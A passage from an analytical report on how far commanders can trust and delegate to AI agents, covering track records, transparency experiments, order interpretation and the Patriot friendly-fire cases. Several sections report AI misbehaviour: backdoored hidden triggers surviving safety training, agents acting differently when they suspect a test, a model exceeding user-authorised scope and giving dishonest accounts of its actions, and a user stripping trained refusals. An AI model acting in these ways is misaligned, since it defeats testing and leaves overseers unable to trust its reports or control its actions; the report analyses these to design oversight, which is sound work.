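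Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures are less reliable. They say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people each saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be only about 1,560 trials with advice before any exclusions. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the first answer. If so, it may have counted people as rejecting the AI's advice when they kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

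In October 2023, Lushenko ran an experiment with serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Nearly 100 officers each read nine descriptions of an AI-enhanced technology in a hypothetical war and rated their trust in working with it on a five-point scale. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its use and who oversaw it. He wrote for the Modern War Institute that officers trusted the technology more when it was precise, non-lethal and under human supervision. They also trusted it more when it protected civilians and their own troops, contributed to the mission and had international oversight. One officer wanted a strike system to be more than 95% accurate if no human could be held accountable for it.

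Nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities took the same survey the following month. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This contrasts with the caution of the West Point cadets, but both the groups and the tasks differed. The trainee officers risked nothing by rating a description, while the West Point cadets had to decide whether to abandon their own answers. Neither experiment put anyone in charge of an agent on a long mission.

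In another survey, Lushenko and Sparrow found that US cadets were more willing to deploy in a "centaur" team, in which humans direct machines, than in a "minotaur" team, in which machines direct humans. According to the podcast Conversations on Strategy, the survey built on *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, an earlier article by Sparrow and Adam Henschke about the future of such teams. The cadets' preference suits an army that wants humans in command, but willingness to direct a machine is weak evidence of whether the machine deserves more freedom.

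An officer's trust in an agent also depends on the army they serve in. For *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one civilian expert. They argue that officers' shared beliefs strongly affect how an army uses new technology. In 1940, for example, French tanks were in many respects better than German ones, but French officers doubted that short-service conscripts could attack with them and kept to defensive methods. Lushenko adds that people sometimes trust AI because they have watched others use it, and commanders set that example. Two brigades could therefore give the same agent very different amounts of freedom, even if it had the same record in both.

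### How long a record an agent needs

Commanders need evidence of an agent's reliability to decide how much to trust it, and the most obvious source is its record. Nichols wants agents to qualify on real missions before units field them. A force could extend this idea by promoting agents that perform well at one level of control to a looser one.

Suppose an army will let a supply agent choose its own routes once it is 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of missions. If the agent's true failure rate were exactly 1%, it would have a 0.99 chance of completing any one mission without failure, and a 0.99<sup>n</sup> chance of completing n missions in a row. The army needs enough missions to bring that chance below 5%:

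0.99<sup>n</sup> < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The agent must therefore complete 299 missions without a failure. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates and for a test designed in advance to allow one failure.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Missions needed with no failures | Missions needed if the test allows one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
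| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At one mission a day, 299 missions would take almost ten months. Even then, an agent that fails on 1% of missions has about a one in twenty chance of passing by luck, so an army that tested twenty such agents should expect to promote about one.

The calculation also assumes that the missions are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Driving the same dry road 299 times in a month is closer to repeating one test than to passing 299 different ones. An enemy who learns how the agent chooses routes will make this problem worse by looking for the conditions in which it fails.

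A colonel can let a captain plan alone without first seeing 299 perfect missions because the colonel has other evidence, including years of shared training and some knowledge of what the captain values. Trust in the captain's character compensates for a short record. If commanders cannot trust an agent in that way, they have to rely more on its record, along with engineering evidence and outside limits on what it can do.

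Giving an agent more freedom based on its track record works best for frequent tasks where failures are tolerable, such as choosing routes or scheduling deliveries, but it works badly for lethal force. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in 10,000 is wrongful, an army would need a record of about 30,000 attacks without a mistake, and it could not responsibly let an unproven agent attack people to build that record. Simulations can supply more trials, but the value of their results depends on how closely they resemble war. An agent can still earn the freedom to choose its route while a human decides whether to fire.

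A good record can also weaken supervision. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supervisor who has watched 299 successful missions may be less alert on the 300th. If promotion leaves a person on the loop, the army should test that person too, for example by inserting occasional faults in exercises and recording how many they catch.

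### When an update resets the record

Unlike a promoted captain, an agent may not be the same system after an update. Retraining changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the underlying model responds. A small change meant to improve one task can alter behaviour on others. Nichols has had this problem with the models he runs at home. He removes refusals that vendors have trained into them, a process he describes as "not surgical", and re-evaluates each model before letting his agents use it. He wants technical certifying officers to re-evaluate a model whenever a military unit retrains it.

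Strictly, the 299 missions are evidence only about the version that completed them. But discarding that record would be wasteful if an update only corrected a place name on a map. A force could repeat a varied sample of old missions and keep part of the agent's record if the new version behaved the same way. The sample would need to include rare situations, such as a flooded bridge, because two versions can behave identically on a thousand ordinary trips and still differ in unusual conditions. Changes to sensors, tools or standing instructions need similar checks even if the weights stay the same.

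Suppose engineers discover that an enemy can mislead an agent that has completed 250 successful missions. The commander can keep the old version, which has a long record and a known security weakness, or adopt a repaired version with little record. Moving the repaired agent back to "ask" for a while would keep it under closer control while it builds a new record. JSP 936, part of Britain's defence rules, already requires continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their lifecycle, according to *Principles into Practice*.

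### What copies share

Copies of an agent can build a record much faster than a person can. If 299 identical agents each complete one mission in different conditions, they can produce the required record in a day. Every later copy of the same version can start with that record, whereas each new captain has to earn the colonel's trust separately.

But copies also share their faults. If 100 supply drivers each have an independent 1% chance of getting lost on a given night, one will get lost on average, and the chance that all of them do is negligible. If 100 copies of one agent all get lost on the one night in a hundred when an enemy jams a particular navigation signal, the average failure rate is still 1%, but no supplies arrive that night. The army can't distinguish these two situations from records of individual missions unless it also records which failures happened together.

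Some faults may never appear in testing. Nichols cites research in which Anthropic deliberately trained hidden behaviour into models, and it survived later safety training. This doesn't show that ordinary agents contain such behaviour, but it does show why a clean record is weak evidence against a hidden trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that only an enemy knows, an agent could complete 10,000 missions without encountering it. Nichols would use foreign models only where the force could survive one such failure.

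An army could reduce the risk of shared failure by promoting a few copies first and by using differently built models for the same task. These models may still share much of their training data, so the army should check whether they fail in the same situations.

### When an agent suspects a test

AI models sometimes say they suspect someone is testing them. This is a reason to doubt the assumption behind testing, that an agent will behave in the field as it did in the test.

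An agent may suspect that it is being tested without behaving better because of it, just as most people who know they are taking an exam are the same people afterwards. Still, the suspicion makes its test record a weaker guide to how it will behave on future missions. If the agent behaves well only when it suspects a test, 299 clean tests are almost no evidence of how it will behave when it doesn't.

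Testers could compare the agent's behaviour when it suspected a test with its behaviour when it did not. But if the agent suspected a test 96% of the time, for example, 300 tests would leave only about 12 cases without suspicion. Even if the agent did not fail in any of those 12, testers could not rule out a failure rate of 20% with 95% confidence. An agent may also suspect a test without showing it in any reasoning that testers can read.

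Records from real, low-stakes missions are therefore more useful than records from staged ones. A supply agent could earn more freedom by making routine deliveries behind the lines, with random checks that look like ordinary work. But even a long record of real deliveries would not show how the agent behaves once it has a weapon, because it could infer from the weapon that the stakes are different.

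## Can a commander and an AI agent understand each other?

A supply agent that has completed 299 missions without a failure can still misread the next order, so before loosening control, an officer needs to know whether the agent understands the mission the same way. A commander may fully understand an agent's reasoning and see that it is pursuing the wrong goal. An agent may also pursue the right goal in a way that makes no sense to anyone watching.

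### What an agent can show its commander

The US Army Research Laboratory developed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, to specify what an agent should show its supervisor. It builds on the work of Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, who described situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe three matching levels of information about an agent. An agent driving a supply truck might provide them like this:

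- **Level 1, what it is doing:** the truck will turn north at the mill.
- **Level 2, why:** the bridge on the planned road is too weak for its load.
- **Level 3, what it expects:** it will arrive twelve minutes late, with a one in five chance of meeting deep mud.

These levels describe information and are separate from levels of control. A commander could have all three kinds of information about a truck and still be unable to stop it.

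### When explanation helped

The clearest success came from an experiment on directing several uncrewed vehicles, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative, and the participant chose between them. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of the SAT model, which differed in how much the agent explained. In three of every eight missions, the agent recommended the wrong plan because it lacked outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. Someone who always accepted the recommendation would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time.

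As the agent explained more, participants made better choices and trusted it more, without any rise in workload or response time. According to Barnes and colleagues, participants at the two higher levels of explanation accepted fewer bad plans and rejected fewer good ones. If the explanations had only made participants more suspicious, they would have accepted fewer bad plans but rejected more good ones.

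Mercado and colleagues had combined predictions and uncertainty in the third level, so they could not tell which of the two helped. Stowers and colleagues separated them in a follow-up and found that adding information about uncertainty improved performance, mainly by helping people reject bad plans, but did not significantly raise trust. In other experiments, with a small robot accompanying an infantry squad, information about uncertainty brought no clear benefit. Knowing that a route has a one in five chance of mud may help a commander who is comparing two routes but distract one who is walking beside the robot.

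### When more explanation did harm

RoboLeader is a software agent that manages several vehicles for one human supervisor. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested it with 60 people aged 18 to 32, who supervised a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, one uncrewed vehicle and one drone. The participants also watched for threats and answered messages from headquarters. Over three missions, RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong.

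The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only the suggestion, the second also saw the reason for it, and the third saw both, along with how many hours old the information was. The table gives the average results.

| Measure | Suggestion only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
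| Good suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Trust score, from 12 to 84 | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |

When the agent gave a short reason, wrong acceptances fell by about two thirds, but adding the age of the information undid most of that gain. Neither a workload questionnaire nor eye tracking showed a significant difference between the groups, so overload is not an obvious explanation. Wright and colleagues blame ambiguity. A participant who learned that a report was six hours old still had to guess whether that made it useless. A better message might state what the age implies, for example that enemy patrols in the area usually move on within two hours.

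The group that caught the most errors also trusted RoboLeader least, though its trust score was significantly lower than only one other group's, the one that saw how old the information was. A commander's trust in an agent is therefore a poor measure of how well the commander understands it.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about the suggested route as well as the current one, which was all they had seen before. The agent's reasons then had little effect on how often participants wrongly accepted its suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. Explanations may help most when people have few other ways to check a suggestion. If so, an independent map or camera could help a commander more than a longer explanation.

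van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, about half of them military, and found a generally favourable trend. But 12 of the 17 used participants who were not experts in the task. One exception is a set of experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. Operators understood the situation better when the system told them what equipment had failed and why. When an agent started up the whole plant, however, separate displays of its activities did not improve their awareness, and they noticed fewer abnormal readings. Watching an agent run a plant is closer to supervising a long military mission than choosing between two plans is.

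The RoboLeader participants also received reasons that researchers had written in advance. A language model composes its own account of what it is doing, which may be fluent but wrong. The experiments show how people use explanations, but commanders also need evidence that an explanation is true.

### From intent to instructions

In Mercado's experiment, people had to correct the agent when it did not know the commander's intent. An agent that receives missions directly needs that intent in a form it can use. *Mission Command for Autonomous Systems (MCAS)* (Martin, Korfiatis and Silva, 2015) proposes letting commanders assign tasks to robots without dedicated operators. This would require fewer people, but it would also remove the operator who turns an officer's words into instructions for the machine.

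In that translation, a goal describes the result the agent should bring about, and a constraint rules out certain ways of reaching it. A preference determines which aim to sacrifice when two conflict, such as giving up speed for concealment in the evacuation story. Delegation limits, such as the vehicle's 5% limit on detours, set when the agent must report. The agent also needs the purpose behind the goal, as a human subordinate does.

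Engineers can write these parts in a formal language, in which every permitted sentence has one meaning for the machine. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet, for example, modelled JSwarm, a language for guiding swarms of machines, on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of Australia. An ontology supplies the vocabulary by defining kinds of things and the relations between them. Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass built Onto4MAT (2022), an ontology for swarm shepherding, in which a few agents steer many others as dogs steer sheep. An ontology for road transport might define a convoy as a group of vehicles with a first and a last member, so that an order could refer to either.

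Barnes and colleagues describe a compromise called Controlled English. People write sentences that look like ordinary English, and software translates them into logical rules about a particular kind of operation. Its developers in the US and Britain set it up to draw inferences about military intelligence. Like any formal scheme, it needs someone to define the relevant concepts beforehand.

Language models accept orders in whatever words the commander chooses. In demonstrations of *LLM2Swarm* (2024), a person told a robot in plain language to leave its original task, and the system turned the instruction into commands the robot could execute. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) has a language model write code to direct reconnaissance drones and adds an onboard verifier. These systems show that plain-language orders can work, but a successful demonstration is little evidence of how often a model will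 misread an order that has two reasonable meanings.

### "Cover the convoy as far as the bridge"

Suppose a commander gives this order to the agent flying the surveillance aircraft, which carries a camera and a jammer. The commander wants the agent to film the road ahead and report any danger until the last truck has crossed. But "cover" can also mean "protect", and "as far as the bridge" could mean that the mission ends when the first truck arrives or when the last one is across.

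A formal language might have separate words for filming and protecting and none for "cover", so whoever enters the order must choose. It would also require an explicit end to the task. The staff might write:

`film(road_ahead) until crossed(last_truck, bridge)`

The staff would add a rule that the agent must report enemy drones and never jam them without permission. This resolves both ambiguities, provided the staff understood the commander. If they chose "protect" by mistake, the agent would follow the wrong instruction exactly.

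The formal order can also fail when conditions change. If the bridge is blocked and the trucks use a ford downstream, the last truck never crosses the bridge. The agent then keeps filming after the convoy is safely across, unless somebody has defined the purpose as getting the trucks over the river.

A language model might handle the ford better because it can infer why the commander cares about the bridge. But it might also infer that "cover" includes jamming and that the task ends when the first truck arrives. If twelve trucks travel 100 metres apart at 20 kilometres an hour, the last is 1,100 metres behind the first, so the agent would leave more than three minutes before the last truck reached the bridge. Both inferences are reasonable, and the commander has no sign that the agent made them.

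### Making the agent say what it will do

A back-brief can expose the mistake before the aircraft takes off. The agent should describe the actions it has planned, because replying that it will cover the convoy as far as the bridge would only repeat the ambiguity. It might say that it will film the road, jam any drone signal within two kilometres, and leave for its refuelling point when the first truck reaches the bridge. The commander can then see both errors, forbid the jamming, and extend the mission until the last truck has crossed.

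The commander should also ask about something the order did not mention, such as what the agent will do if the bridge is blocked. An agent that answers "wait at the bridge" has missed the purpose of the order, even if it described the original plan perfectly. Such questions take time, so the staff could prepare two or three for each type of mission, choosing those where a wrong answer would do the most damage.

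The back-brief has to describe the plan the machine will execute. If one program writes the plan and a language model separately summarizes the order, the summary may be correct while the plan is wrong. Engineers could generate the back-brief from the final instructions to the aircraft and replay those instructions on a map. The commander would then see the aircraft turn away while eleven trucks were still on the near side.

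*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) points to a way to combine plain speech with formal checking. Temporal logic is a notation for conditions such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which suits orders about what must happen and when. Software can reject a plan that breaks such a formula, but it cannot check whether the formula expresses what the commander meant, so the back-brief is still necessary.

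In experiments with this system, non-experts took 48 seconds on average to plan, compared with 101 seconds by hand. The system also cut the average number of interactions between human and swarm from 3.49 to 0.79. Having fewer interactions has a drawback for a commander, because each one is a chance to catch a misunderstanding. Experts used the interactive features more often than non-experts (1.1 times on average, compared with 0.3), and their plans scored higher for quality (9.8, compared with 9.0). The experts might have planned better anyway, but these results don't support treating fewer interactions as a goal in itself.

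### Language models in staff exercises

Evidence from military planning suggests that people may not question a machine's plan closely even when they have the chance. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

In one, a team of staff officers asked Donovan for solutions early in a war game set in the Pacific. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team built on it and took thirty minutes to notice the problem. Even then, one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

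A clear, confident restatement of the mission in the agent's back-brief may become the commander's own picture of it, so that the commander checks the plan against the agent's version of the intent. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before consulting the model. Before reading the back-brief, a commander could likewise write down when the mission should end and what the agent must not do.

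In the other exercise, Army strategists prepared policies in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan did not bring it up. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI inherently cannot reason about unprecedented situations. The exercise can't support so broad a conclusion, because the students missed Taiwan too and many later models are far more capable than GPT-4o. It does show that a model may fail to point out something its users have overlooked. A back-brief would not reveal the omission if the commander had overlooked the same thing.

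Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. They also report that in experiments with staff officers from US Army Northern Command, language models were unreliable at calculation, geographic reasoning and remembering information over long periods. Those findings may soon be out of date. The finding about the team that kept to a bad plan is likely to last longer, because it concerns people and a more persuasive model could make the problem worse.

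### Understanding a limit and keeping to it

An agent can restate its limits correctly and then exceed them. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, CNA, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026) gives two reasons. The model would push ahead on a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done.

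OpenAI calls the first problem "scope authorization", which is close to what a delegation limit requires. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help but worse at staying within what the user had allowed, so an army can't assume that a more capable agent will be more obedient. OpenAI did stop the release. These were also a company's tests of a general-purpose model, so they do not show how often a military agent would overstep.

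The second problem is that the commander may receive a false account of the agent's actions. Even level 1 of the SAT model, the simplest, depends on an accurate one. If the surveillance agent jams a signal and reports that it only filmed the road, a fuller explanation will make the commander more confident in a false report. The army needs a separate record, such as a log from the jammer, to check the agent's reports.

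### Why nobody agrees on a measure

Researchers do not fully agree on how to measure how well a person understands a situation. One method pauses a simulation and asks factual questions, while another asks people to rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment that used both and found that transparency improved awareness as measured by the factual questions but not by the self-ratings. They suggest that self-ratings may measure confidence.

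An agent's understanding is harder to measure, because an agent can answer questions about an order correctly and still act on a different reading. It can also misread the order and still act correctly, when both readings happen to lead to the same action. For example, if the convoy has only one truck, the agent's mistake about when to leave the bridge makes almost no difference.

A successful mission therefore doesn't prove that the robots understood it. De Cubber, Le Flécher and colleagues argue in *Human-agent teaming between soldiers and unmanned ground systems in a resupply scenario* that mutual understanding between soldiers and robots must be flawless in stressful, unstructured operations. In summer 2022, soldiers and ground robots carried out a resupply mission in Belgium, and the researchers judged it highly successful because the robots met all the main requirements. This result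 shows that the system worked that day, but not how much of the success came from the robots' grasp of the mission rather than from good planning software and a scenario that suited them.

Other proposals measure the team as a whole. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) sorts possible indicators into five groups: mission performance, interaction, mission complexity, the swarm's automation and the human's state. It assumes the mission has fixed and definite objectives, so it leaves out the difficulty of interpreting an order. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2020), Huang, Cooke and colleagues propose measuring awareness, trust, workload and resilience across crews of future combat vehicles, and say their measures still need testing. A team could score well on all these measures while a human quietly corrected the agent's misreadings.

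### What a test would have to show

The more a commander delegates, the more an agent needs to understand. An agent that must ask before jamming needs to recognise that jamming requires permission. One that may jam first and report afterwards also needs to judge whether the commander would want it to jam. The table suggests a test for each of the four settings used earlier for the surveillance aircraft. Each row adds to the requirements above it.

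| Setting | What a test would have to show |
|---|---|
| Human: a person makes the choice | The agent identifies the right place, object and stopping point, however the commander words the order, and adds no steps of its own |
| Ask: the agent waits for approval | It recognises which actions need permission, and people who read its proposals reject the bad ones without rejecting more good ones |
| Tell: it acts and reports at once | It chooses as the commander would in situations the order did not cover, and its reports match an independent log |
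| Free: it acts and keeps a log | It does this through whole missions without reminders, and recognises when the order no longer serves its purpose |

Rewording an order is an easy first test. Testers could write the convoy order in ten ways that mean the same thing, then write an eleventh version that changes one detail, such as replacing "the last truck" with "the first truck". The agent's plan should stay the same for the first ten and change for the eleventh. If the plan is the same for all eleven, the agent may be ignoring that detail.

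The RoboLeader experiments are a model for testing "ask", because Wright and colleagues counted how often participants accepted bad suggestions and how often they rejected good ones. An army would need to repeat the experiments with serving officers and with explanations the agent itself produces. Some of those explanations should be wrong, so that the army can see whether officers notice.

For "tell", testers could write 50 situations that an order does not mention, such as the blocked bridge, each with several possible responses. The commander would record the preferred response to each before seeing anyone else's. The agent and several experienced officers would then receive only the order and the situations. The officers are included for comparison, because human subordinates misread intent too. If the officers match the commander in 42 cases on average and the agent in 44, the agent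 has done about as well as they have, but 50 cases are too few to show that it is better.

The total number of disagreements can hide the most serious ones. Two agents might each disagree with the commander six times, one about where to refuel and the other about whether to jam signals near a hospital. Testers should set a separate pass mark for each function, and a much higher one where a misreading could kill someone.

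## Can a human still intervene in time, and what should the agent do out of contact?

An agent that understands its orders will still make mistakes, and a human on the loop is there to catch them. To do so, that person must notice the mistake, have time to act and have a working link to the agent. Experiments, two air-defence systems and simple arithmetic suggest that armed forces cannot assume that any of these conditions will hold.

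### What automation does to attention

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared people working with different degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control. Automation counted as greater if the machine did more within one function or took over a later function in the sequence from gathering information to acting. The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 means the outcome always rose with automation and −1 means it always fell.

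| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation improved routine performance but left people less able to recover when the automation failed. It probably also reduced workload, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance and two experiments found that it strongly increased workload. No intermediate level of automation provided the benefits without making recovery harder.

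People's recovery worsened most steeply where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and recovery was −0.90. One explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to follow the situation closely enough to take over. This supports Sharkey's objection to having an operator approve a single target selected by a program. But the figure is fragile, because the results for individual experiments imply that only two of the six that crossed the boundary measured recovery. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were also students.

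Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied nuclear operators, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, with some studies reporting that drivers looked away from the road much more often. A commander should therefore expect supervisors to lose some awareness as an agent does more, but should not rely on any particular estimate of how much.

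### Aegis and Patriot

Two American air-defence systems have let crews choose between levels of control since the 1980s. Aegis defends ships and Patriot defends forces and sites on land. In both, a radar tracks aircraft and missiles, software classifies the tracks, and the system can launch a missile without human approval if the crew allows it.

| System and setting | What happens before a launch | Approximate level, out of ten |
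|---|---|---|
| Aegis, usual US Navy practice | A human must approve | 5 |
| Aegis, supervised | The system fires unless a human stops it | 6 |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | An operator must authorise the launch | 5 |
| Patriot, automatic | The system fires unless an operator stops it | 6 |

Aegis crews make many of their decisions before they sail. Montgomery (2019) explains in *Trust in the Machine* that they write "doctrine statements", if-then rules for classifying tracks. The rules use a track's position, speed and course, and whether it answers an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should recognise. For example, a rule might classify a fast object as hostile if it is flying straight at the ship and gives no friendly reply. Crews should update the rules when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

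The US Navy adds a human decision before launch and a keyed switch that can disable the launchers. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, interviewed Aegis operators about this practice. They regarded lethal force as the commanding officer's responsibility, and they did not fully trust the system. Its rules can interact in ways operators do not understand, and weather or a cluttered coastline can make the radar show objects that do not exist.

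Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming dangerous. She imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea that has its launchers locked and less than five seconds to respond to missiles flying at three times the speed of sound. Her scenario is fictional, but real missiles at that speed cover about a kilometre a second, so an officer who takes 45 seconds to approve a launch lets them come about 45 kilometres closer.

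Human judgment can also fail under pressure. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) attributes this to overloaded commanders facing several threats at once. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, believes more automation in combining and processing the data might have prevented it.

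Patriot's automatic mode had a different origin. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and identification is harder. Its automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few points to influence an engagement.

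The Army first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for direct human control. Hawley says Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent, and that his warnings in 1992 changed nothing.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

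The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were too broad for the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its crew. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had a poor view of the wider air situation. The battery's crew followed the rules of engagement.

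By this account, the crew decided to fire, so requiring human approval would not have been enough to save the Tornado. The operators needed independent information, or more time. The Ministry of Defence thinks that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Commanders responded by trying to give themselves a chance to check again before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then electronic interference caused the radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor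 homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

Hawley writes that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. Two settings, each sensible, together meant that an order to prepare the launchers caused them to fire. Supervisors need to see what level of control is in effect and what their next command will do under it. A console could have warned the director that making a launcher ready would cause it to fire at the reported missile.

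Friendly aircraft also vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a rare error could make up a large share of the shots. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken engagements amounted to about one per 20,500 sorties. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the total number of American Patriot engagements at 11, which means 18% of them were mistakes.

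The Ministry of Defence also criticised the Army for training its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had "atrophied".

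A general who asked Hawley to investigate described the Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, objected to "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too deadly for crews with so little training. Hawley also blames earlier decisions by designers and commanders. As the machine took over more of the work, they gave too little thought to what remained for the crew and whether people could do it.

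The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. The Air Force went further after the second shootdown, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. It was never tested in that situation because no more Iraqi missiles came.

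ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Patriot partly supports this, since crews in 2003 could do little more than choose a mode. But the Army later changed its command arrangements and taught operators to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley still considered their training too short, and he thinks it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise such a system reliably. He still supports a high level of automation against a large missile attack, when operators who try to control too much could be overwhelmed.

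### How many agents one person can supervise

Even an attentive supervisor can run out of time. The share of a supervisor's time that requests take up is:

load = agents × requests per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

Suppose ten agents each make 12 requests an hour, and each request takes 45 seconds to answer:

10 × 12 × 45 ÷ 3,600 = 1.5

The supervisor would need 90 minutes to answer an hour's worth of requests. If the agents keep working while they wait, they make 120 requests in the first hour and the supervisor answers 80, so the next request waits half an hour. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue cannot grow indefinitely, but the agents are idle at least a third of the time. The supervisor could keep up by spending only 30 seconds on each request and never taking a break, but would probably approve some requests without checking them properly.

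A load below 1 can still cause delays because requests do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 45 seconds to handle, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is 45 × load ÷ (2 × (1 − load)) seconds. The table is for agents that each make 12 requests an hour and keep working while they wait.

| Agents | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
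| 3 | 0.45 | 18 seconds |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 minute 8 seconds |
| 6 | 0.90 | 3 minutes 23 seconds |
| 10 | 1.50 | Keeps growing |

Adding a sixth agent triples the average wait. Requests also tend to arrive together in combat, because the same ambush or jammer affects several agents at once. If ten agents ask for help at the same moment, the last waits six minutes and 45 seconds, even on a day with few other requests.

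Robotics researchers use a similar calculation. *FleetScape* (2026) describes "fan-out", an estimate of the most drones one person can control, based on how long a drone can work alone and how long each interaction takes. If each agent works alone for five minutes between 45-second interactions, the fan-out is between six and seven. The table suggests that a supervisor with that many agents would already have long queues.

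*Reverse to Advance* (2026) applies the load calculation to robots learning four object-handling tasks. From measurements of a single robot, it estimates that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. The paper did not test ten robots together, and it acknowledges that an average cannot show how long robots would wait if several needed help at once.

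Military field studies have involved many more robots. In DARPA's OFFSET programme, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, according to *GURU* (2026), but the measured workload repeatedly crossed a threshold for overload. Workload depends on how often the robots need help as well as how many there are. If each request takes 45 seconds, a person with 100 agents could keep the load at 0.75 (busy 75% of the time) only if each agent asked for help about once every 100 minutes.

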